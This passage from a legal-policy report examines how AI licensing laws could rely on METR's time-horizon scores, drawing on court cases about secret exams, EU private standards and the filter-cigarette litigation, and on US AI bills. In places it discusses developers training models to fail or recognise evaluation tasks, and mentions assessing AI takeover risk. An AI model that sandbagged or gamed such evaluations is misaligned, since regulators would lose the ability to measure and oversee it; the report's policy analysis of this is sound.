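| SWAA (very short software tasks) | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| HCAST (mostly longer software, machine-learning and security tasks) | 28 | 129 | 157 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All tasks | 34 | 194 | 228 |

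A model that has trained on a task may complete it from memory. METR's public listings ask developers not to train on the examples, but this request is weak protection. METR found that many recent models' 80% horizons fell when it left out the public tasks. Training on the public tasks could explain the drop, but so could a difference in subject matter between those tasks and the rest.

Under a licensing law, publishing all 228 tasks would also help developers who wanted to train their models to fail the test, so secrecy would protect the law's effectiveness as well as METR's research.

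When METR tests a model that only its developer can run, the secret tasks pass through the developer's computers, so METR has to trust a company whose legal duty depends on the result to keep them secret. Any inspection rules would have to cover the developer's records of the test.

### Secret examinations and secret scores

Governments already use tests, such as bar examinations, whose questions candidates may not see beforehand. In 1975 the Fifth Circuit held that Georgia did not have to give candidates who failed its bar examination a hearing to review their results, because they could retake it. Candidates knew the subjects and could prepare for them, and the state ran the examination. A developer also knows the subjects METR tests and can study 34 examples, but it has no right to a second test.

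A 2017 case about teachers in Houston had the opposite outcome. The school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. A federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The judge thought the company could keep its formula secret, but that the district should stop using the scores for dismissals if the secrecy made those dismissals unfair.

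METR's figures are easier to check than those scores. Its formula is public, so a developer with METR's record of successes and failures could repeat the calculation. The developer could not check whether a private task was faulty or whether a reviewer had wrongly treated a success as cheating. These risks are real, since METR has had to remove or alter faulty tasks before. A rule can fairly rely on secret tasks only if someone independent of METR can examine them when a developer contests a result.

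### Letting outsiders check a secret test

METR already comes close to publishing its method while keeping the questions secret. It could publish more sample tasks, along with the tasks it retires, so that outsiders could judge old results. This would help only slowly, because METR reuses most of its tasks. A regulator could also require METR to tell the developer whether its model passed or failed each task, with the tasks identified only by code numbers, so that the developer could find mistakes in the calculation without seeing the tasks.

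Sealed inspection would allow a deeper check. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1979, a union challenged aptitude tests that Detroit Edison, an electricity company, had used to reject workers for better jobs. The company refused to give the union the questions but offered to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice. The Court held that the labour board had gone too far in ordering the company to give the questions directly to the union. METR could make a similar offer to an expert who does not work for an AI company and agrees not to for some years.

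New Jersey's experience with breath tests suggests that such inspections can find mistakes. Before the state's supreme court ruled on a new machine in 2008, independent experts examined the manufacturer's private software and found an error that could affect results when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court approved the machine but required the state to deal with the error. An expert inspecting METR's tasks might similarly find a few bad ones without discrediting the whole test.

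A right to another test would help with random errors, but the law would have to prevent developers from choosing their best result. Suppose a system is really above the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring below it on each independent test. If the developer may take three tests and use the lowest score, its chance of avoiding the licence is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Combining all the results would remove most of this advantage, but it would not correct a faulty task that appeared in every test. Developers would therefore also need a right to appeal to an official who could order a sealed inspection and exclude the task.

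Car regulation shows how public and secret tests can be combined. After investigators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might also test cars in other, unannounced ways. Manufacturers still knew the limits and the standard test. An AI regulator could likewise define the legal duty using a public set of tasks, and use a private set to catch models that had learned to fail the public ones.

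That would need far more than 34 public tasks. The regulator also could not treat every difference in scores between the two sets as cheating, because an honestly trained model can do better on one set, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did.

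## European courts on private standards and test methods, 1958 to 2026

European Union law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes emit, and requires them to be measured by a private standards body's methods. Dutch anti-smoking campaigners argued for eight years that those methods gave readings far too low, and lost in October 2026. The case is a close precedent for a licensing threshold in METR hours, because the legislature set the limits and left the measurement method to a private organisation.

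### How European product law uses private standards

For most products, European law sets essential requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger the children who use it, without prescribing a test method. The European Commission then asks a private standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC, to write a detailed "harmonised" standard. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes its number and date in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A product that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance in some other way. The EU's AI Act uses the same system.

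*The end of the "paywall" for standards*, an article from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, counts 3,614 harmonised standards among the 24,982 that CEN and CENELEC had in early 2026. When CEN or CENELEC revises a harmonised standard, the new edition creates no presumption until the Commission publishes its reference, so public officials decide when the privately written text takes legal effect. Wording B of the example clause, which follows METR's current version, requires no such decision by officials.

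EU legislation calls harmonised standards voluntary, but *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the future of European standardisation, describes more than a decade of rulings that cast doubt on this. In one of them, *Fra.bo* (2012), a private German association that certified pipe fittings had added a 3,000-hour test to its standard and cancelled an Italian company's certificate when the company supplied no result. German law presumed that certified fittings were suitable, and few customers would buy any others. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the association, although private, had to follow the EU's rules on free trade between member states. If companies' ability to sell AI systems in Europe depended on METR's figures, METR might have to follow those rules too.

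In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority may delegate only clearly defined executive powers to a private body, and must be able to supervise their use. The authority may not delegate discretion to make policy. A developer could cite *Meroni* to challenge an EU law with wording B, because METR would choose new tasks with no public body supervising the choice.

### Cigarettes with holes in their filters

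A 2014 directive limits each cigarette sold or made in the EU to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It requires these amounts to be measured by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which a machine smokes the cigarette. One ISO standard covers each substance, and a fourth covers the accuracy of the results.

Manufacturers make tiny holes in the filters. During the machine test, clean air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, but smokers cover most of them with their fingers and lips. In June 2018, the Dutch public health institute RIVM reported results from a different method, Canadian Intense, in which laboratories tape the holes shut and set the machine to puff harder and more often. According to Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022), the district court that heard the case, every filter cigarette sold in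 the Netherlands exceeded the limits by a wide margin under this method. *Een vergelijking tussen de WHO Intense-methode en de ISO methode*, a later study for the Dutch product safety authority, used a similar method from the World Health Organization (WHO). None of the brands tested met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide, and three met the nicotine limit.

It is less clear how far the ISO readings fall short. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported tar at up to 26 times "the official norm". Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) put the highest excess at more than fifteen times for all three substances. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating* (2026), on the campaigners' own website, TabakNee, gave an average of two to three times. Twenty-six times the legal limit would be 260 milligrams of tar from a cigarette that holds less than a gram of tobacco.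 The highest multiples therefore probably compare two readings for one heavily ventilated brand, and the average is a better guide.

In the summer of 2018, the foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and 14 other parties asked the safety authority to take the cigarettes off the market. The authority refused because the cigarettes passed the test the law prescribed. The foundation's best argument was that the directive defines emissions as substances released when a product is used as intended, and nobody smokes the way the test machine does.

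### The ruling of February 2022

The Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive was valid and which method counted. According to *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court's press release on the judgment, the judges held that only the ISO methods counted, because the directive referred to them in mandatory terms and mentioned no others. They also reasoned that a single method kept differences between national tests from obstructing trade.

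The judges held that lawmakers may refer to a private body's standards if the reference is "clear and precise and predictable in its effect", and that the reference to ISO met that test. The foundation had also objected, relying on the WHO's tobacco treaty, that tobacco companies took part in writing the standards. The judges held that this did not invalidate the directive, because the treaty requires governments to protect their policies from the industry's interests but does not forbid all participation.

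The judges would not consider the studies of filter holes that the Rotterdam court had cited, because they were newer than the directive. The validity of an EU law depends on what its makers could have known when they adopted it. This rule is reasonable in general, but the result here was odd because by 1980 researchers had already described smokers blocking filter holes. If an EU law adopted a dated version of METR's method and someone later found a serious flaw in it, the flaw would not by itself make the law invalid.

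The ISO standards were not published in the Official Journal, and ISO's national members charge for them. The judges therefore held that the standards bind companies, which can get the official text from those members, but not the general public, which is bound only by standards published in the Official Journal. If a standards body revises a standard, only the version published there binds the public.

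The judges also said that if the ISO methods did not bind someone, a national court would have to check whether the method in use was scientifically suitable for measuring what a cigarette emits when smoked as intended, and whether it gave a high level of health protection. They did not explain what it means for a test method to "bind" a campaign group that makes no cigarettes.

### What the Dutch courts did next

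The cigarette makers' association told the Rotterdam court that whether the standards bound the foundation made no difference, because nobody was enforcing anything against it. The foundation replied that the authority had rejected its request by relying on a text the public could not freely read.

In November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled that the ISO standards could not be enforced against the foundation and that the method was inconsistent with the directive, because it took too little account of blocked holes. It ordered the authority to take a new decision with a view to enforcement. In a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the government explained that manufacturers could go on using the ISO method but the authority could not use it to reject a private person's complaint, so a cigarette that passed its manufacturer's test could still fail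 after a complaint.

The government agreed with the campaigners about the science but appealed because it wanted a firmer legal basis before acting against manufacturers. In another letter, Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), it wrote that the tobacco industry had developed the prescribed method and that the alternative imitated smoking much more realistically.

The Dutch appeal court sent further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them on 21 April 2026. The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), explains that everyone in the case had seen the ISO standards, so the foundation could not insist on another method. On 13 October 2026, the appeal court annulled the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reported that no further appeal is possible.

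TabakNee suggested that people who had not read the standards might have more success. That would be a strange rule, since it would reward complainants for not reading them. TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court* describes a narrower reading of the 2022 ruling, which Advocate General Emiliou, the judges' adviser in the case, had discussed. On that reading, a court may use another method only if the manufacturers lack access to the standards. This makes more sense, because the manufacturers are the ones who have to comply, but the 2026 ruling relied on what the foundation had seen.

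The Commission can change the methods itself when science or internationally agreed standards make this necessary. According to TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing*, a lawyer at the 2025 hearing strongly agreed that the provision on methods needed amending, but said that the legislature or the Commission had to do it.

### How closely the case fits a time-horizon threshold

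Under both the tobacco directive and the example clause, a company can design a product to score low on the test. Filter holes lower the machine's readings more than they lower what smokers inhale. A developer could similarly train a model to fail a few of METR's tasks without making it much less useful to customers.

Unlike the example clause, the directive defined the measured quantity independently of the private method. That definition did not help the campaigners, because the directive also made the ISO methods compulsory. If a legislature added a general definition of dangerous capability to the clause but kept the words "as measured under", officials would probably still have to accept a misleading METR figure unless the law expressly allowed them to reject it.

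The manufacturers' association also argued that the limits and the method belong together, pointing to the Commission's statement that the limits assumed measurement by the ISO method. The limits do depend on the method, since 10 milligrams with the holes taped shut is a much stricter limit than 10 milligrams with them open. But this is a reason to revise the number and the method together, as Pennsylvania did with its disability threshold, rather than keep a poor test.

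ISO eventually adopted a method with the holes covered. According to the foundation's account in the Rotterdam judgment, about 40 laboratories in a WHO network had agreed on such a method in 2012, without the tobacco industry, and ISO followed in 2018. ISO gave its method a new number, 20778, so a law that required "the latest edition of ISO 4387", the tar standard, would not have included it. METR might similarly publish a better measure alongside its time horizons, perhaps under another name, and wording B would then still refer to the worse one.

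The two measures differ mainly in who can carry out the test. Any approved laboratory with a smoking machine can apply the ISO method, and the directive bars the tobacco industry from owning or controlling the laboratories that check the results. METR's time horizons depend on tasks that only METR and a few others may see. A European developer could argue that the method does not bind it because it has no access to the "official and authentic version". The government could reply that the tasks are only equipment, not part of the method. The tobacco rulings don't settle this, because the ISO standards had no secret part.

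Wording A, which names the January 2026 version, would probably count as a clear and precise reference, although METR's freedom to choose the agent software makes this less certain. Wording B would be harder to defend, because a developer cannot predict the effect of a version that METR has not yet written.

### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

The tobacco directive made the ISO methods compulsory by naming them. Harmonised standards have legal effects without being compulsory. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier after crushed stone used under a youth centre in Dublin caused the floors and walls to crack. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. The judges relied on the Commission's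 role in requesting the standard, supervising the work and publishing the reference. They also held that the presumption of conformity did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale.

METR's method would not become EU law by this route, because the Commission neither requested it nor supervises it. A law would have to name the method, as the tobacco directive names its test methods.

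If a standard is law, people have a strong claim to read it. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit from the American copyright cases, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholars, reports that the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on legal certainty, openness and the rule of law. It also identifies two open questions: whether the Official Journal must now print the standards in full, and whether they remain under copyright.

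The 2026 tobacco ruling went further on access. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) explains that access to compulsory ISO standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must pay for it. The public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property rights. CEN and CENELEC (2026) stressed that the judges had again not ruled on whether copyright exists. This seems correct, but a copyright is worth less to its owner if it cannot stop people from reading the text for free.

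The financial damage has been small so far. The German standards body DIN told KAN that it had not yet lost money, partly because it reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. People can read 446 harmonised standards on its website but must pay to download or print them. Slovenia uses tax revenue to make harmonised standards free.

If a European court treated METR's private tasks as part of a compulsory method, the EU would have to give everyone access to them, which would spoil the test. A European legislature would therefore need to define the method to clearly exclude them.

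### References to versions nobody has written yet

The tobacco directive cites the ISO standards by number, without dates. The Dutch rules that implement it name particular editions, such as the 2000 edition of the tar standard with its 2008 amendment. A new ISO edition would not change the Dutch rules until a minister amended them.

German law handles dated references much as American federal agencies do. Under Germany's main statute on air pollution and noise, a regulation may refer to an expert body's publication only if it includes the date and details of where to obtain the text. The government must also deposit a copy in the patent office's archive.

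The Federal Constitutional Court allows dynamic references from one legislature's law to another's, within limits that it derives from democracy, the rule of law and the federal system. Most German legal scholars think that a compulsory dynamic reference to a private standard goes too far, because parliament would hand lawmaking to people voters cannot remove. Wording B is a reference of this kind.

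German lawyers treat a law differently if it states the duty in general terms and uses private standards only as evidence of what the duty requires. Many German statutes require companies to follow the "state of the art" or the "generally accepted rules of technology". Judges often presume that a company has met this duty if it follows the current DIN standard, but an opponent may show that the standard is out of date. DIN can revise its standards as often as it likes because the duty comes from the statute and a judge can depart from the standard.

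The Constitutional Court approved this technique in 1978 in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act required precautions that matched the state of science and technology, which critics thought was too vague. The judges replied that rigid safety rules in the statute would hinder safety more than promote it, because knowledge kept advancing. The same argument applies to AI, where TH1.1 went out of date within months.

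A German-style clause might require a licence for any system that can carry out long, complex projects without supervision, with that ability judged by the state of science. It might treat METR's latest figure as strong but rebuttable evidence, so METR could revise its method without changing the law. As under the Kansas approach to medical ratings, developers whose systems were near the threshold could not rely on the figure alone. They might also wait years for a court to interpret the general wording.

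German judges are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties. In 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down an offence in a beef-labelling law because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules were crimes. In 2020 it upheld a similar offence in food law, where the statute limited the ministry's choice more tightly. A German clause that punished unlicensed deployment with prison and applied whichever version of METR's method was current would be harder to defend than either offence, because a private organisation in another country would be making that choice.

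## What AI laws and bills refer to, 2024 to 2026

No law in force in December 2026 appears to base a duty on a time-horizon figure. To identify the most capable AI models, lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several AI laws refer to outside standards, but for judging how well a company manages risk, not for deciding which models need a licence.

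The table lists the main references in laws from the EU and four American states. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

| Law | What it refers to | Follows revisions? | Legal effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations of training compute | No | Presumption that a model poses systemic risk | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Harmonised standards | Only after the Commission publishes the new reference | Presumption of compliance | Standards bodies, then the Commission |
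| EU AI Act | Code of practice | Not tied to one edition | One way to show compliance | Participants; the Commission assesses the result |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations of training compute | No | Decides which developers the law covers | State legislature |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Unnamed national and international standards | Not specified | Large developers must explain how they use them | The standards' authors |
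| Colorado's 2024 act (since replaced) | NIST's AI risk framework, "latest version" | Yes | A defence, and a factor in judging a company's precautions | NIST |
| Texas's AI act | NIST's generative AI profile, "most recent version" | Yes | Part of a defence | NIST |

### Why lawmakers count training compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is appealing because others can verify it and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A developer therefore knows early whether the law will apply. By contrast, METR can't measure a time horizon until there is a model to test.

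The drawback of a compute threshold is that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, a company may be able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. A time horizon measures capability more directly, but a long horizon on software tasks doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 defined the models it covered by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. For its reporting duties, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

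California came closer to a capability threshold with SB 1047. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models whose training compute was large enough that they could be expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024, judged by "benchmarks commonly used" for leading models. The bill named no benchmark, so a private test like METR's could have counted if enough people used it.

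That wording had an advantage over wording B of the example clause, which follows METR's current version. If a benchmark's author made the test harder, the 2024 model's score would fall along with the new model's, so the revision alone would be less likely to move a model across the threshold. But someone would have to keep suitable 2024 models available for retesting, and METR has found that developers withdraw old models.

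The legislature later dropped the capability test and added a training cost of more than $100 million as a second condition. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold, but the cost condition would have stayed in the statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

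The institute's analysis recommends considering who should write each part of a definition. A legislature's definition is hard to change but hard to challenge in court. An agency can update a definition more easily and usually knows more about the subject, so a specific test that needs frequent revision probably belongs in a regulation. The agency still needs authority from the statute, and federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. If Congress defined frontier models by compute alone, an agency that tried to switch to a definition based on hours would probably lose in court.

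### The EU's threshold and the power to change it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under Article 51, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

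The Commission itself can also designate a model, after considering seven criteria in Annex XIII. One of these covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. A METR time horizon would be natural evidence of autonomy, but it would not decide the designation alone, because the Commission also has to consider factors such as the model's size and number of users. If METR then revised its method, the model's legal status would not change unless the Commission changed it. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months.

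Article 51 also offers the most direct way to add a time horizon to a law already in force. The Commission must use delegated acts to change the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block these acts. The Commission could therefore add a dated version of METR's measure without a new law. If it added "METR's current version" instead, Parliament and the Council could object only once, and METR could change the measure afterwards. A developer would then have a good argument against this reference under *Meroni*, the 1958 ruling against giving private bodies discretion over policy.

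This threshold is out of date, even though the EU has the power to update it. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU left the threshold at 10^25 when it amended the Act in July.

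If the Commission is slow to change its compute threshold, companies at least have a stable number to plan around. An official who must approve each METR revision might be just as slow, but METR's method goes out of date faster than a compute threshold does.

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This resembles the German technique of stating a duty in general terms and looking to experts' current practice for what it requires. If most experts came to regard METR's newest tests as the state of the art, a developer might have to run them or equally good ones, even though the Act never mentions METR. The developer could still argue that another test was better.

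### European standards that arrived late

The AI Act gives harmonised standards their usual presumption of compliance, both for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. The standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law amending the Act, postponed the main high-risk duties by at least a year, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It attributes the delay partly to missing standards and partly to member states not having set up the necessary authorities.

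Lawmakers thought it too costly to apply those duties without a harmonised standard, even though none of them legally required one. A licensing law would depend more on METR, because nobody could say which systems needed a licence without a current figure.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, as long as no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption, and the Commission must repeal them once it publishes the reference to a standard that covers the same duties. This fallback is sensible, but it needs staff who can do the work when the standards bodies don't, and the amending law lists common specifications among the things that were late.

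Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice until a standard exists. The EU's AI Office organises the drafting and may invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from outside experts and civil society groups. A company that doesn't adhere to the code must show another adequate way of complying. The original Act let the Commission formally approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power because the code has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission still publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, which provides some public supervision of a document that the regulated companies helped to write.

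### California and New York

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto of SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The 2026 version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two thresholds.

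In both states, the framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards" and the industry's best practices. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. A company therefore has no duty to follow a new edition of a standard, though it might have to explain how it handles one. This avoids most of the delegation problem because no outside author gets power over the company. It also gives the public less protection, since a company can comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

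The frameworks could nevertheless give a METR figure some legal force. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models. Under SB 53 it must also "comply with" its own framework, and it can face civil penalties if it does not. Suppose a company wrote that it would add security measures once a model reached a 40-hour time horizon under METR's current method. If METR revised its method and the model's time horizon rose from 35 hours to 45, the company would have to add the measures or break the law.

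This would be a dynamic reference, but one the company had chosen. The company could switch to a dated version by amending its framework, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. So it would have little ground to complain that the state had put it under METR's control. But the public might complain if the company changed its measure just as a model was about to cross the threshold.

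California's legislature keeps control of its definitions, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model and the two definitions of developers. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training or deployment that the law would apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A time horizon would do badly on the first two criteria and better on the third, though few outsiders can run METR's private tasks.

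The legislature can ignore the department's advice, so a yearly report may achieve nothing. New York's version gives officials more power. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have authority to make rules when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority broad. But the compute threshold is part of a statutory definition, which an agency generally can't override.

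Governor Hochul complained that the original New York bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity", and asked for changes that brought it closer to California's law. Aligning the two laws also lets a developer use one calculation in both states.

Both states let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting safety incidents. A Californian developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rules, and breaking the federal requirements then also breaks state law. The document must be at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. If it no longer is, California's Office of Emergency Services must withdraw the designation. The initial check and the duty to withdraw make this much safer than a reference to the latest edition that no official supervises.

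### Why Colorado and Texas could follow NIST

Colorado passed an act in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions such as hiring and lending. It required companies that used these systems to have a reasonable programme for managing risk, and listed the "latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the guides to what was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework or a recognised equivalent. The state's attorney general could designate other frameworks. Colorado has since replaced the act.

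Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, uses a similar technique. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through an internal review. The review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. The profile applies NIST's general framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

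Following the latest NIST document is different from following a private organisation's. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, so voters can hold a president and Congress responsible for what it does. It asked for public comments on drafts of the framework, and anyone may read and copy the final text for free. Much of the Pennsylvania court's objection to the medical association's disability guides therefore does not apply to NIST.

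They don't remove the objection completely. Texans elect only a small part of Congress, and courts in South Dakota and Oklahoma have struck down state laws that followed federal agencies' future decisions. A public author can also revise a document for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Colorado's act against discrimination would have adopted that revision automatically, even if the state's legislators disagreed with it. METR is less exposed to political pressure of this kind.

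NIST's framework also has a different purpose from METR's measure. It offers organisations guidance on finding and managing risks, and NIST does not use it to score products. A court may conclude from a new edition that a company's old precautions were inadequate, but it would have to look at what the company did. Under wording B, a new METR number alone would determine whether a developer needed a licence.

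The stakes are lower still when a law makes following a document a defence rather than a duty. A Texas company does not break the law by ignoring NIST. If NIST publishes a stricter profile, the company can adopt it, follow another recognised framework or go without this part of the defence. The federal drug law's old variation clause gave manufacturers a similar choice.

A sudden revision could still take away a defence that a company facing a large penalty had counted on. The defence requires only substantial compliance, which should reduce this risk. Courts would probably accept a changing reference more readily here than in wording B, because the legislature wrote the prohibition and NIST affects only one way to escape liability. A capability threshold could not easily work as a defence, because its purpose is to decide who has the duty.

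### Federal proposals in 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The discussion draft was meant for comment and had no legal force.

OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also need regular assessments by private organisations certified by CAISI. OpenAI did not specify the thresholds. It left CAISI to work with developers, academics and others on ways to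 measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, published a detailed critique under the same title. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the plan relies on measurements nobody has agreed on and never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on that term. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered four years later. The companies being measured would also help write the methods.

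Khan's worry about the order of events is the most serious. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear with nothing usable to replace them. Amtrak's punctuality law was similarly once left without a valid measure. OpenAI partly anticipates the problem, since it would delay mandatory evaluations until CAISI had enough staff and expertise, but it does not clearly say that the state laws should stay in force until then.

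METR's revisions are a good reason not to write a measurement method into the statute. Letting CAISI, a public body, choose the method would avoid the private delegation problem. But Khan says OpenAI's plan leaves out the notice, public comment and reasons that federal law requires when an agency changes binding rules. Those steps would slow updates, but they would give developers warning and some way to challenge a bad update.

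Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's plan is closer to the example clause, because a test result could decide whether a company may sell its product. The choice of test would therefore matter more than in OpenAI's plan, where a bad result leads to disclosure and recommendations.

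The executive order relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), it asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework. For a developer, this secrecy may be worse than wording B, because even if METR changes its method without warning, anyone can read the new one.

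### Private verifiers and proposals to slow development

Some proposals would give private testers an official role without naming a test. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general would have reviewed each organisation's plan and could have revoked its designation.

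Under this approach, the government approves the tester, and the tester keeps its own methods up to date. That suits a fast-moving field better than having the government approve every revision, but officials may learn that a method is poor only after testers have used it to certify many models, as happened with credit ratings. OpenAI's plan gives the government tighter control because CAISI would both write the methods for measuring self-improvement and certify the organisations that use them. Khan questions whether the country needs a new industry of assessors. There are roughly five leading developers, so government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

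In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published proposals that gave private measures a larger role. Its *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, none of which uses a time-horizon threshold. The paper followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

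The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Another would require companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured progress, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the private research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

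The index would raise some of the same problems as METR's time horizon. Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulty together, so new results can change an older model's score. The difference is that the government would decide whether a higher score justified a lower compute allowance, and could disregard a change that came from a new benchmark. If a law lowered the allowance automatically, the government could not disregard such a change.

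Another option would let companies use AI for their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group mentions a capability score as an alternative but calls it more complicated. A training date is simpler because it doesn't change when somebody revises a benchmark. The rule would still need inspectors who could recognise AI research, and the nine-month wait might allow a far more dangerous model in one year than in another.

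The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, if the government could run such a system well. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average, for example 1% a month. This comes closest to the purpose of a safety law, but the figure would depend far more on judgment than METR's does. The group acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that bias would be hard to prove. It also notes that METR's own report on risks at the leading companies gave no numerical estimates of risk.

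## Ways to write the clause and what each one costs

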